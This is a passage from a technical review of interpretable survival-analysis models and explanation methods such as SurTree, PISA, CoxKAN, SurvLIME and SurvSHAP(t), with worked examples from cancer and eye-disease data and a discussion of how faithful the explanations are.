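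The algorithm can use a black box to speed up its search. It assumes that no small tree will beat the black box on a given group of patients, and stops searching within that group once it has matched the black box. This can miss the best tree, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is optimal if the black box does at least as well as the optimal tree on every training patient. The final tree remains readable because it doesn't contain the black box.

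Average run times on nine datasets ranged from 0.08 to 8.8 seconds. The trees fitted the training data better than those from three greedy programs, with fewer leaves, and also predicted well for held-out patients. Zhang and colleagues, including Rudin, compared them only with other readable models and acknowledge that it is unclear whether such small trees can match black boxes. This is more cautious than Rudin's general claim about accuracy.

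SurTree, which Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović (2024), in *Optimal Survival Trees*, introduced, also solves the branches separately, but it scores trees differently. It gives each leaf a multiplier θ for the hazard of the whole population:

θ = deaths in the leaf / deaths expected from the population's hazard.

If a leaf had 30 deaths and the population's hazard would have produced 20, θ is 1.5. SurTree therefore assumes proportional hazards between leaves, although survival trees in general do not. It could overlook a treatment that prevents early deaths and causes an equal number of late ones, since θ would be close to 1 with and without the treatment.

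Huisman and colleagues used SurTree to measure how far other methods fall short of the best possible tree. On simulated training data, SurTree's score was up to 34% better than CTree's, a greedy program, but the advantage was much smaller for new patients. On real datasets, SurTree ranked patients better than CTree by a statistically significant margin, but both averaged a C-index of about 0.67 across the 14 datasets that both finished. The largest gap on any of these was 0.03, in CTree's favour. Patterns like the two-drug example may be uncommon in real records, and a tree that is optimal for the training patients also fits some of their chance patterns.

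### Turning a network into a formula

A small tree cannot easily represent risks that depend on several variables at once, because each question normally concerns only one. *CoxKAN* (2024) uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network to obtain formulas that can combine variables. This network learns a separate curve for each connection and only adds the results, whereas an ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the sums through a fixed function.

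With one layer, it is an additive model. A second layer allows interactions, because curves and sums together can produce a product:

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].

During training, CoxKAN uses penalties to push unneeded connections towards zero so that the software can remove them. The software then replaces each remaining curve with a simple formula of nearly the same shape, such as a square or a logarithm, which gives one equation for the log-hazard. *SurvKAN* (2026) points out that CoxKAN keeps the proportional hazards assumption.

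The last step is an approximation, so a formula that is close to the network's curve may not be the best formula of its length for predicting survival. Schlender, Romme and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *PISA* by searching for formulas that predict survival directly.

### Evolving formulas for breast cancer

PISA uses genetic programming, which starts with many random formulas, recombines parts of them and keeps the better results. Each candidate is a set of up to three formulas. A formula can contain at most 15 variables, constants and simple operations, such as addition, division and "less than or equal to". The search rewards both a high C-index and short formulas. It returns a range of models, from very short to longer ones that predict better, and a doctor can choose among them.

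The formulas then become the inputs to a Cox model or a survival tree with at most three levels. Finally, PISA turns each model into a flowchart that assigns patients to risk groups, and merges groups whose survival doesn't differ significantly.

The team developed models on 1,546 Dutch patients whose breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and tested them on 696 German patients. The best tree-based flowchart had six groups and a C-index of 0.671. It uses the level of progesterone receptors in the tumour and this score:

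(oestrogen receptor level ≤ age) + size² + affected nodes + menopause − 2 × hormone therapy.

The first term is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Tumour size is coded 0, 1 or 2, and the terms for menopause and hormone therapy are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Consider a 60-year-old woman who is past the menopause and has had no hormone therapy.

| Characteristic | Contribution to the score |
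|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor level of 30, below her age | 1 |
| Medium-sized tumour (code 1) | 1 |
| Four affected lymph nodes | 4 |
| Past the menopause | 1 |
| No hormone therapy | 0 |
| Total | 7 |

Suppose the flowchart first asks whether the score is above 5 and then whether the progesterone receptor level is above 20. Her score is 7 and her progesterone receptor level is 15, so she answers yes and then no. That puts her in a high-risk group, whose Kaplan–Meier curve is her prediction. If she had received hormone therapy, her score would be 5 and she would follow the other branch. (These cut-offs are only illustrative.)

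The best Cox-based flowchart had four groups and a C-index of 0.688. To make it, PISA divided patients into bands by their predicted log-hazard and trained a decision tree to predict each patient's band from the formulas. The flowchart only approximates the Cox model, so it would explain that model imperfectly. But the C-index was calculated for the flowchart itself, so a hospital could use the flowchart without the Cox model.

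On the same German patients, the black-box neural network DeepSurv had a C-index of 0.668, and two versions of CoxKAN had 0.678 and 0.683. So a flowchart that sorts patients into four groups scored higher than DeepSurv, which can give every patient a different risk. However, Schlender and colleagues highlighted these two flowcharts because they scored highest on the German patients, and when researchers use test data to pick the best of many models, part of that model's lead is usually due to luck.

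### Short formulas and meaningful ones

PISA uses the length of a formula to measure how easy it is to understand, which Schlender and colleagues admit is a crude proxy. The tree-based score illustrates this limitation, although most of it is easy to read. It resembles a point score in which a large tumour counts as much as four affected nodes and hormone therapy offsets two nodes.

The first term is odd because it compares a receptor level with an age in years. If a laboratory reported receptor levels in a unit ten times larger, every value would be ten times smaller and many more women would meet the condition. The term sets a cut-off that rises with age, from 45 at age 45 to 75 at age 75. That could make medical sense if receptor levels normally rise with age. It could also be a coincidence, if most cut-offs in that range work about equally well and "age" was the shortest way to write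 one. Researchers could test this by replacing age with a fixed number, such as 60, and checking whether predictions get worse.

The Cox-based flowchart contains a stranger comparison, "progesterone receptor level ≤ menopause". Menopause is coded 0 or 1, so this identifies women whose receptor level is almost zero, about a fifth of the Dutch patients. Very low receptor levels are a plausible warning sign, but menopause serves mainly as a small number to compare them with.

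The flowchart's other formula is harder to follow:

(2 × affected nodes + age + hormone therapy) / (2 × menopause + size + affected nodes).

The formula fits on one line but is still easy to misread. Lower values mean higher risk. For the 60-year-old woman, the value is 68/7, or 9.7. With one affected node instead of four, it would be 62/4, or 15.5, so more affected nodes mean higher risk, as expected. Schlender and colleagues write that older patients have lower values. But age appears only in the numerator, so if nothing else changes, the value rises with age and the predicted risk falls. They may have meant that older patients have lower risk, since they also suggest that the other formula already accounts for the danger of advanced age.

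### Repeating a study of spinal metastases

PISA's developers also repeated a study from their own department on cancer that has spread to the spine. Doctors need to know how long these patients are likely to live, because a demanding treatment may not be worthwhile for someone with only weeks left. In the original study, researchers chose variables by hand, fitted a Cox model and divided patients into four groups. The developers built the PISA model on the same 1,043 patients and tested it on 339 from a Dutch trial.

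PISA reached much the same conclusions. Every model used the Karnofsky score (a rating of how well a patient manages daily life), the presence of metastases in internal organs, and a clinical profile that classes the cancer as favourable, moderate or unfavourable. Three flowcharts with five or six groups had C-indexes between 0.671 and 0.680, higher than that of the original four-group version. Schlender and colleagues conclude that PISA can replace the manual work, but here it started with variables that earlier researchers had already chosen and prepared, which is a large part of that work.

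One tree-based flowchart uses the formula

(moderate profile + organ metastases + 329.296 / Karnofsky score)².

For a patient with a moderate profile, organ metastases and a Karnofsky score of 70, this is (1 + 1 + 4.70)², or about 45. The square is unnecessary. The sum is always positive, so squaring it doesn't change the order of the patients, and a tree could divide them the same way without the square. The search penalises length but didn't remove it.

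The Cox-based flowchart has a more serious flaw. It is a grid with the Karnofsky score down the side and combinations of profile and metastases across the top. One column is for patients with an unfavourable profile and metastases in "both or neither" of two sites, the brain and other organs. A patient with an unfavourable profile, a Karnofsky score of 60 and both kinds of metastasis therefore gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient with neither, and a better one than a patient with only one kind.

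The error comes from a formula that, for these patients, reduces to (brain metastases − organ metastases)², which is 1 for a patient with only one kind of metastasis and 0 for a patient with both or neither. There was little data to correct it, because only 3.4% of such patients in the development data, and one patient in the test data, had both. Schlender and colleagues noticed the problem in the flowchart. They suggest choosing another of PISA's models or running the search again with a rule that forbids this pattern.

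The flowcharts may also be out of date. The development data are more than 15 years old and the test data about 25, and cancer treatment has improved since then.

### Evolving the whole tree

PISA evolves its formulas but builds the tree with a greedy algorithm. The 2026 study by Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten compared this approach with two alternatives. The first uses SurTree to build the tree from evolved yes-or-no formulas. The second evolves the formulas and the tree's structure together, so it can keep a weak first split that leads to good later ones. Both alternatives minimised the integrated Brier score instead of maximising the C-index.

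The table shows C-indexes for three-level trees and other models. The first dataset is the one with Dutch and German patients, and METABRIC is another breast cancer dataset.

| Model | Dutch and German patients | METABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree, original variables | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| SurTree, original variables | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Greedy tree, evolved numerical formulas | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| SurTree, evolved yes-or-no formulas | 0.672 | 0.649 |
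| Fully evolved tree | 0.676 | 0.661 |
| Random survival forest | 0.668 | 0.630 |
| CoxKAN, better of two versions | 0.683 | 0.650 |

Better input variables improved the C-index more than a better tree search did. Evolved formulas raised the greedy tree's C-index by 0.041 and 0.051, while switching from greedy splitting to SurTree with the original variables changed it by −0.004 and +0.014. Optimal and evolved trees easily solved the artificial problem described earlier, but on real patients the greedy tree did about as well as they did once it had good formulas.

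The fully evolved tree is much faster to find because the computer doesn't have to build a new tree for each candidate set of formulas. The first round of the search took 45 minutes on one processor core, compared with 19 hours for greedy trees with numerical formulas.

The differences between the best models are too small to rank them. For each method with evolved formulas, the table again gives the model that did best on the test patients. The published 95% intervals, such as 0.681 to 0.687 for the greedy tree with evolved formulas, are for the average C-index over 100 random resamples of the test patients, which varies only a tenth as much as the C-index of a single resample. An interval for the tree's C-index itself would be about ten times as wide, or roughly 0.65 to 0.71. Comparing models on the same patients is more precise than this interval suggests, but probably not precise enough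 to separate 0.684 from 0.676.

### Images and small patches

All these models need variables that a doctor can interpret. A doctor can't interpret the brightness of one pixel in a photograph of the retina, and few could judge a risk formula built from the activity of thousands of genes. A neural network has to turn such data into more useful variables first, but designers can still make the later steps readable.

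In *Interpretable-by-design Deep Survival Analysis for Disease Progression Modeling*, Gervelmeyer, Müller and colleagues built a neural network that predicts when an eye will reach the late stage of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The network examines small overlapping patches of a photograph of the eye, each covering just under 1% of the image, and gives each patch a positive or negative score for evidence of risk. The average score determines the eye's log-hazard in a Cox model. A penalty during training pushes most of the scores towards zero, so only a few areas stand out.

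A map of these patch scores accurately shows the last step of the prediction, because that step uses only the scores. A doctor can see on the map which patches raise the average and by how much, but not why the network gave them those scores. The model also can't use relationships between distant parts of the retina, since it scores each patch separately.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The model used images from a study of 4,757 people. At two years its time-dependent AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.942 and 0.939 for two black boxes. At five years it was 0.938, compared with 0.948 and 0.945. Its Brier scores were slightly worse at both times. Replacing the patch-based network with an ordinary one improved the results, so the small loss probably came from working with patches.

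An eye doctor on the team examined 120 high-risk patches from 20 images and found known signs of the disease in 88% of them. This is encouraging, but all the images came from eyes that later reached the late stage and for which the model made confident predictions. Such eyes may show signs of disease in many places, so it is hard to know how well the model picks out the important patches without comparing them with randomly chosen ones from the same eyes.

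### Similar patients as explanations

Prototype models explain a prediction by showing similar examples. *Multimodal Feature Prototype Learning for Interpretable and Discriminative Cancer Survival Prediction* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatProto, which combines microscope images of tumours with genetic data. FeatProto divides survival times into intervals and uses a neural network to turn each patient's data into a list of numbers. For each interval, it stores the lists of some typical patients and some unusual ones as prototypes. It then compares a new patient's list with the prototypes and predicts the interval whose prototypes are most similar. Jiang and colleagues report that it predicted survival better than leading alternatives on four cancer datasets.

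A doctor can look up the cases behind a prediction, but their similarity is calculated from lists of unlabelled numbers. Two tumours might be close because of their cell structure, or because the same laboratory stained both slides. The prototypes, or typical cases, also change during training, when the software blends them with new patients. If each update keeps 90% of the old prototype, the original patient contributes only 35% after ten updates (0.9¹⁰), and the prototype no longer represents any one person.

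Censoring is also a problem because the model assigns patients to time intervals by length of follow-up. Unless it treats censored patients differently, someone who left the study early in good health could become a prototype for early death.

### Named concepts and hidden information

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores concepts that people understand, such as inflammation or rapidly dividing cells, and a second, usually simpler, model predicts survival from those scores alone. If the second model is a Cox model, each concept has a hazard ratio. *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models* (Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this design to censored data. Borole, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to gene activity and clinical data from breast cancer patients in *Can interpretability and accuracy coexist in cancer survival analysis?* They report that their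 model, ConSurv, performs as well as the best existing models while giving biologically meaningful explanations. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events* describes A-CEM, a concept model that predicts survival from tumour slides and allows concepts with more than two categories.

The explanations from all these models depend on whether each concept's score measures what the concept's name suggests. A score can fail to do this through concept leakage, where it carries information that the name doesn't cover.

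Suppose a network is trained both to score inflammation from 0 to 1 and to predict survival. Two slides are equally inflamed, but one shows a more aggressive tumour, and no concept in the model describes aggressiveness. The network can improve its survival predictions by scoring the aggressive tumour 0.95 and the other 0.80. Both scores correctly indicate inflammation, but if the coefficient for inflammation is 5, the difference multiplies the hazard by exp(0.75), or about 2.1. A doctor would conclude that inflammation had doubled the patient's risk, when the increase actually reflected the tumour's aggressiveness.

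In this example, checking the second model's arithmetic would not reveal the error, even though all of it is visible. Testing whether the network recognises inflammation would not reveal it either, because the network classifies both slides correctly. A better test is to replace the scores with a pathologist's yes-or-no judgements and measure how much worse the survival predictions become. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the scores carried extra information, although yes-or-no answers also discard real differences in the degree of inflammation. Developers can reduce leakage by training the network only to recognise the concepts and passing on yes-or-no answers instead of scores. The model then loses any useful information that its list of concepts leaves out, so its accuracy depends more on whether experts chose the right list.

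## How explanation methods for black-box survival models work

Random survival forests and large neural networks have no table of coefficients to read, but they can predict a survival curve for any set of input values, even one that no real patient has. Most post-hoc methods rely on this by running the model on many altered or invented patients and summarising how the predicted curves differ. Most of them therefore work with almost any survival model.

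### Imitating the black box with a readable model

Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME*, explain one patient's prediction by fitting a Cox model to the black box's predictions for people like her. The method takes the trained black box, its training data and the patient's values, and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate a baseline cumulative hazard from the training data.
2. Generate artificial patients whose values are close to hers.
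3. Record the cumulative hazard that the black box predicts for each of them.
4. Give more weight to the artificial patients who resemble her most.
5. Find the Cox coefficients that best reproduce the recorded cumulative hazards.

The last step minimises the sum, over all artificial patients and all time intervals, of

weight × length of interval × [log H(t | x) − log H₀(t) − (b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ)]².

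Here H is the black box's cumulative hazard, H₀ is the baseline and x is the artificial patient. The full version adds a correction for comparing logarithms instead of hazards. Taking logarithms turns the Cox formula into a sum, which makes the best coefficients easy to compute. The method outputs one coefficient per variable, and multiplying each by the patient's value for that variable gives a ranking of the variables for her.

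In their experiments, Kovalev and colleagues generated points within a distance of 0.5 from the patient. Unless the analyst rescales the variables, this distance equals only half a year of age but a large change in a blood test whose normal value is about 1. Langbein and colleagues object in their review that the explanation depends on such settings and that the developers gave no reason for their weighting formula.

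SurvLIME also averages any effect that changes over time into a single coefficient. Suppose each extra unit of a drug lowers the black box's log cumulative hazard by 0.5 throughout the first half of follow-up and raises it by 0.5 throughout the second. If all times count equally, the best coefficient is zero, which suggests that the dose doesn't matter.

*SurvLIME-Inf* (Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov, 2020) minimises the largest gap between the two log cumulative hazards instead of the squared gaps. This simplifies the computation but keeps the Cox model. *SurvBeX* (Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov, 2023) replaces the Cox model, because hazards may not be proportional even among very similar patients. It uses the Beran estimator, a Kaplan–Meier curve that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the patient in question. The coefficients set how much each variable counts towards resemblance,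 and the method chooses them so that the curves match the black box's. Only the squares of the coefficients affect the result, so they indicate how much a variable matters but not whether it raises or lowers risk.

*SurvNAM* (2021) approximates the black box with a neural additive model of the kind described earlier. According to *SurvBeNIM* (2023), training minimises the distance between the additive model's cumulative hazards and the black box's. The analyst trains the additive model on artificial patients near a given patient to explain that patient's prediction, or on the training patients to explain the whole black box. In both cases, the output is one plot per variable.

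SurvNAM fits its curves to the black box's predictions, whereas CoxNAM fits similar curves to the patients' actual outcomes. The black box predicts a complete curve for every patient, so SurvNAM doesn't have to handle censored outcomes, but it also copies the black box's mistakes. Langbein and colleagues ask why the additive model should not replace the black box if it can imitate it so well, a question Rudin also asks about explanatory models in general.

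### Dividing a survival curve among the variables

Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, explain the survival function without fitting a second survival model. Their method takes the trained model, one patient and a sample of other people. At each time, it starts from the average predicted survival in the sample, fills in the patient's values one variable at a time and records how the average prediction changes. The size of each change depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

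φⱼ(t) = average over all orders of [e(t, variables before j, and j) − e(t, variables before j)].

Here e(t, D) is the average predicted survival at time t when the variables in D are fixed at the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the sample. The result, φⱼ(t), is variable j's SHAP value at time t. Repeating the calculation at every time produces a curve for each variable.

In the two-factor Cox model from the opening section, predicted five-year survival is 90% with neither factor, 72.9% with one and 38.7% with both. If half of all people have factor A and half have factor B, independently of each other, the average prediction is 68.6%. For a patient with both factors, setting A to present lowers the average to 55.8%, a change of −12.8 percentage points. Setting B to present as well lowers it to 38.7%, a change of −17.1 points. The two changes swap if B is set first, so each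 factor's SHAP value, the average over both orders, is −14.95 points.

The two values add up to −29.9 points, exactly the difference between the patient's 38.7% and the average of 68.6%. This is local accuracy, which holds at every time:

S(t | x) = average S(t) + φ₁(t) + … + φₚ(t).

SurvLIME has no such guarantee, because the black box's curve may not be one that a Cox model can produce.

A factor's SHAP curve can dip and recover even when its hazard ratio is constant. Here each hazard ratio is always 3, but each factor's SHAP value is only −2.4 points at the earlier time when baseline survival is 99%. Very late in follow-up, the values return towards zero because hardly anyone survives and there is little survival left to lose. A curve that clearly changes sign is better evidence that the model has learned a changing effect. Krzyziński and colleagues also divide each value by the total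 size of all the values at that time, which makes constant effects look much flatter.

Averaging over every order of the variables is slow, since eight variables have 40,320 possible orders. The software can instead average over a random sample of orders, or it can predict survival for many combinations of known and unknown variables and estimate all the SHAP values with a weighted regression. With eight variables, a combination with one known variable gets 20 times the weight of a combination with four. To rank the variables for a patient, the software measures the area between each variable's curve and zero.

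*Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) introduces GradSHAP(t), a faster method for neural networks. It uses gradients, or slopes, which measure how much the predicted survival changes when one input changes slightly. The slope at the patient's own values is not enough to measure an input's effect. If risk rises steeply until age 80 and then levels off, the slope for an 85-year-old patient is nearly zero, even though her age has greatly lowered her predicted survival.

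GradSHAP(t) therefore picks a random reference patient from the data and moves in a straight line from that person's values to the patient's. It measures the slopes at random points along the way and multiplies the average slope for each variable by the difference between the two people:

φⱼ(t) ≈ average of (xⱼ − rⱼ) × slope of S(t) for variable j at r + α(x − r).

Here x is the patient, r is the reference patient and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the line. Using many reference patients avoids having to choose a single neutral one. A patient with zeros for every blood test would be a bad choice because a zero can indicate a serious illness.

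A neural network can compute the slopes for all variables in one backward pass, so the method stays fast with many inputs. In Langbein and colleagues' tests, it was much faster than SurvSHAP(t). The method can't explain a random survival forest, because the forest's predictions change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

The researchers applied the method to a network that predicts survival with brain tumours from microscope images, age, sex and two genetic markers. One 43-year-old man had a mutation associated with longer survival but lacked a second favourable genetic change. His predicted survival was above average in the early months and below average later. The mutation raised his predicted survival throughout, though by less over time, while the image lowered it throughout. Langbein and colleagues warn that such contributions describe the model, not what causes longer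 survival.

### Variables that act together

A SHAP value combines a variable's own effect with its share of any interactions. SurvSHAP-IQ, which Langbein and colleagues introduced in 2026, separates them by adding a term for each pair of variables. For the patient with both factors, the five-year prediction becomes

68.6 − 12.8 (A) − 12.8 (B) − 4.3 (A and B together) = 38.7.

The pair term shows that having both factors lowers survival by more than the sum of their separate effects. This comes only from converting hazards into survival probabilities, as the opening section explained. To check whether a model has learned that one variable changes another's effect on the hazard, an analyst should therefore apply the method to the log-hazard, where this pair term would be zero.

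Pair terms can also reveal that two features carry overlapping information. In a boosted-tree model of eye cancer survival, a small tumour and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their pair term was negative. Langbein and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that slow cell division raises predicted survival less when the tumour is small.

However, the number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. The model's nine variables form 36 pairs, each with its own curve, while 70 variables would form 2,415. Exact calculation is practical only up to about ten variables. With more, the software has to approximate.

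### Effects across all patients

A partial dependence plot shows a variable's average effect on the model's predictions. To examine a treatment, the analyst sets it to "no" for every patient, leaves their other values unchanged and averages the predicted survival curves, then repeats this with "yes". Langbein and colleagues used this method to obtain the crossing curves for the treatment that helped at first and harmed later. For a continuous variable such as age, the analyst uses a range of values and plots the average predicted survival at several times.

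An average can hide opposite effects. If a treatment raises predicted survival by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 20 points for the rest, the average curves with and without treatment coincide. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing each patient's curves separately.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. The analyst calculates the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, at each time, then shuffles the variable's values among the patients and calculates the score again. If shuffling blood pressure raises the Brier score at five years from 0.15 to 0.18, its importance at that time is 0.03. The calculation uses real outcomes, so it has to allow for censoring. It does not show whether high blood pressure raises or lowers risk. Langbein and colleagues applied the method to German breast cancer data and found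 that a Cox model and a forest relied mainly on the same five variables, particularly for predictions between 500 and 2,200 days.

A related method, leave-one-covariate-out, removes a variable and retrains the model. Its results can differ sharply from those of shuffling. Suppose two blood tests contain the same information and the model uses only the first. Shuffling the first test's values makes the predictions worse, but removing the test and retraining does little harm because the new model can use the second. Shuffling is therefore better for finding out what the existing model uses, while retraining is better for deciding whether a hospital can stop doing a test.

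### Impossible patients and unused variables

Shuffling values, or fixing some variables while the rest vary freely, can create people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old who went through the menopause at 50. The black box will still predict a survival curve for her, but it was trained on no similar patients, so the prediction may be arbitrary. The explanation then partly reflects predictions that don't apply to any real patient.

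This happened in the earlier simulation, where two nearly identical variables had strong opposite effects on the hazard. The forest had hardly any training patients with a high value of one and a low value of the other. Partial dependence plots include such patients, and they showed little effect for either variable. Accumulated local effects plots recovered both effects. To draw one, the analyst divides a variable's range into short intervals. For the patients whose real values lie in an interval, the analyst moves the value from one end to the other and averages the change in predicted survival. Adding up these average changes across the intervals gives the curve. The artificial patients stay close to real ones because each value moves only slightly.

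SHAP methods can avoid impossible patients by respecting correlations. When the software fills in a patient's age, it then averages only over values that are realistic for people of that age. This has a different drawback, which a model that predicts survival from age alone can illustrate. Suppose predicted survival is 60% for the older half of the population and 90% for the younger half, so the average is 75%. Grey hair is in the records, but the model ignores it. Among older people 80% have grey hair, compared with 20% of younger people. For an older patient with grey hair, the SHAP values in percentage points are:

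| Order | Age | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | −15 | 0 |
| Grey hair first | −6 | −9 |
| Average | −10.5 | −4.5 |

Learning that someone has grey hair lowers her expected survival from 75% to 66%, because she is probably old. Grey hair therefore gets 30% of the credit for the prediction, even though the model doesn't use hair colour. If the software instead lets the variables vary independently, grey hair gets no credit and age gets the full −15 points.

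Langbein and colleagues prove that, for the log-hazard, the version that accounts for correlations can attribute an effect to a variable the model doesn't use if that variable is correlated with one whose effect changes over time. The independent version attributes no effect to the unused variable. They chose the independent version for SurvSHAP-IQ because they wanted to describe the model rather than the data.

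Calculating SHAP values without accounting for correlations between variables is the right approach for checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden variable. A researcher looking for variables that carry information about survival may prefer to account for those correlations. The two versions can give different SHAP values for the same patient and model, so the reader needs to know which one the software used.

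### The smallest change that would lengthen predicted survival

A counterfactual explanation describes how a patient's values would have to change for the model to give a better prediction. Kovalev and Utkin (2020), in *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, look for the smallest change that raises the predicted mean survival time by a chosen amount r:

minimise the distance between z and x, subject to m(z) − m(x) ≥ r.

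Here x contains the patient's values, z contains the altered values, and m is the mean survival time, which equals the area under the predicted survival curve.

For a Cox model, the answer is exact. The mean depends only on the weighted sum of the variables, so the method calculates how far this sum must fall and then finds the nearest values that achieve it. Suppose two standardised measurements have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, and the sum must fall by 0.5. The smallest change lowers the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. However, if one of the measurements is age, the patient can't lower it.

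For a forest or neural network, Kovalev and Utkin use particle swarm optimisation. The search starts with 2,000 candidates, including the training patient who meets the target with the smallest change, if any training patient meets it. In each of 1,000 rounds, every candidate moves towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has found. The result never needs a larger change than that training patient, but a smaller change may still exist.

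The mean is a poor target because it depends on what happens after follow-up ends. Suppose a study ends after five years with 60% of patients still alive, and patients lived about four years on average during the study. If the yearly hazard is 0.10 from then on, the mean survival time is about 10 years, but if it is 0.05, the mean is about 16, and the study can't show which is right. For the Cox model, Kovalev and Utkin set survival to zero at a chosen point after the last recorded time, so the mean depends partly on how long the study lasted. A five-year survival probability would avoid this problem as long as follow-up lasts five years.

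Kovalev and Utkin illustrate their method with a patient who took one tablet and would have relapsed later with three. Langbein and colleagues point out that this treats a prediction as a causal effect. They add that the method does not limit how many variables change, does not check that the altered patient is realistic, and does not handle categorical variables such as tumour type. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) still describes counterfactuals for survival models as relatively underexplored, and extends them to machines whose sensor readings change over time.

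### Comparing models, including those people can already read

These methods let an organisation choose a model for its accuracy and decide afterwards how to explain it, which is much of their appeal to people who defend black boxes. They also let it compare very different models in the same unit. When Krzyziński and colleagues simulated a variable that helped at first and harmed later, its SurvSHAP(t) curve changed sign for a forest but not for a Cox model. In a study of 299 people with heart failure, the same comparison showed that the two models treated one woman's platelet count differently, but it could not show which model was right.

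Some clinical papers from 2026 also apply SHAP to penalised Cox models, such as the lasso, although readers can already see the coefficients. On the log-hazard scale this adds little. If the variables vary independently, the SHAP value is simply

coefficient × (patient's value − average value).

If the coefficient for age is 0.04 per year and the group's average age is 60, a 70-year-old's age contributes +0.4. These contributions put variables with different units on a common scale, but anyone with the coefficients and averages could calculate them by hand.

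On the survival scale, SHAP expresses each factor's contribution in percentage points for one patient at one time, which a table of hazard ratios does not. Readers can easily mistake this number for the benefit of removing a risk factor. In the two-factor example, B has a SHAP value of about −15 points for the patient with both factors, but removing B would raise her predicted survival from 38.7% to 72.9%, a gain of 34 points. The SHAP value is smaller because it compares her with an average in which half of the people already have B. A doctor who has the Cox formula and its baseline can calculate the 34-point gain directly, and it is probably closer to what the patient wants to know.

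SHAP explanations of a lasso model also reflect the lasso's weaknesses, such as shrunken coefficients and an arbitrary choice between equivalent blood tests. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations can even attribute part of the prediction to the dropped test, although a reader of the formula would see that the model doesn't use it.

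## How faithful the explanations are

To test whether an explanation is faithful to its model, researchers often check whether the contributions sum to the prediction, or whether the explanation ranks the variables in the same order of importance as the model does. Patients and doctors usually want to know how the prediction would change if the patient stopped smoking or had lower blood pressure. An explanation can pass both checks and still mislead them about this.

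### Contributions that sum to the prediction

By construction, SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any gap in the sum comes from approximation error. Krzyziński and colleagues measured this gap for a Cox model and a random survival forest on simulated data and found it was around one ten-millionth of the size of the predictions. SurvLIME's gaps were much larger.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two requirements. Consistency means that people with the same explanation get the same prediction. SHAP achieves this perfectly, simply because its values sum to the prediction minus a constant. LIME, the general method that SurvLIME adapts, does not. Sufficiency is stricter and requires the same prediction for everyone the explanation applies to. If the explanation for one patient's high risk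 is that she smokes and is over 70, every smoker over 70 should have a high predicted risk. Dasgupta and colleagues don't apply this requirement to SHAP, because it is unclear which other patients a list of contributions applies to.

An unfaithful method could also produce the right total. If a program always credited the whole difference between a prediction and the baseline to age, its contributions would sum correctly, and people with the same explanation would get the same prediction, even if the model ignored age.

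### One hazard ratio, many SHAP values

In the two-factor Cox model from the opening section, each factor triples the hazard at all times and is present in half of all people. The table shows values for the patient with both factors as baseline survival falls. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Baseline survival | Her predicted survival | SHAP value of each factor | Gain from removing one factor |
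|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91.4% | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 38.7% | −14.9 | 34.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.2% | −9.3 | 12.3 |

When baseline survival is 0.50, the model predicts 50% survival with neither factor, 12.5% with either one alone and 0.2% with both. The average over the four combinations is 18.8%. Setting one factor to "present" lowers the average to 6.3%, and then setting the other to "present" as well lowers it to 0.2%. Averaging the two changes gives −9.3 points for each factor.

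The SHAP values sum correctly in every row, but they never equal the gain from removing a factor. No fixed multiplier would convert one into the other, because the gain is 2.4 times the SHAP value in the top row and 1.3 times in the bottom row. A factor's SHAP value also shrinks between the last two rows, although its hazard ratio is always 3.

The values also depend on which people the software compares the patient with. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) notes that in practice the average comes from a limited set of reference patients. If only 10% of them had each factor, the SHAP values in the middle row would be −23.8 instead of −14.9 for the same model and patient.

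Even the ranking of factors can change with the scale. Suppose a patient has factor A but not B, and baseline survival is 0.90. On the log-hazard scale, A contributes +0.55 and the absence of B contributes −0.55, so they are equally important. On the survival scale, A contributes −10.7 percentage points and the absence of B contributes +14.9. The factor she lacks therefore ranks above the one she has, although both factors enter the model identically.

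### Theorems and simulations

Langbein and colleagues proved in 2026 that the choice of scale causes such distortions quite generally. Their decomposition of the log-hazard recovers the variables' separate effects if the variables are independent and the log-hazard is a sum of those effects. Constant effects then stay constant, and no interactions appear. On the hazard and survival scales, interactions appear even for a plain Cox model, and effects that are constant in the log-hazard can appear to change over time.

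In the two-factor example, the false interaction even changes sign over time. The pair term for A and B is −4.3 points when baseline survival is 0.90 and +6.3 points when it is 0.50, so the factors seem to reinforce each other at first and offset each other later.

The log-hazard scale has a smaller problem of its own. If the effect of a pair of variables changes over time, one of the variables can appear to have a changing effect by itself. One of the team's simulations included the term

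0.2 × x₁ × x₃² × log(t + 1).

In these data, x₃² averages 1, so averaging over x₃ leaves 0.2 × x₁ × log(t + 1), which the method assigns to x₁ alone. The curve for x₁ therefore changes over time, even though the separate effect of x₁ is constant in the true formula.

This was one of ten simulations, each with three independent variables and 1,000 people. The simplest used a plain Cox formula, and the others added nonlinear effects, interactions and effects that changed over time. The team applied SurvSHAP-IQ, their method with pair terms, to the true formulas, so a poorly trained model could not distort the results. On the log-hazard scale, the curves matched the theorems. On the survival scale, pair terms appeared even for the plain Cox formula.

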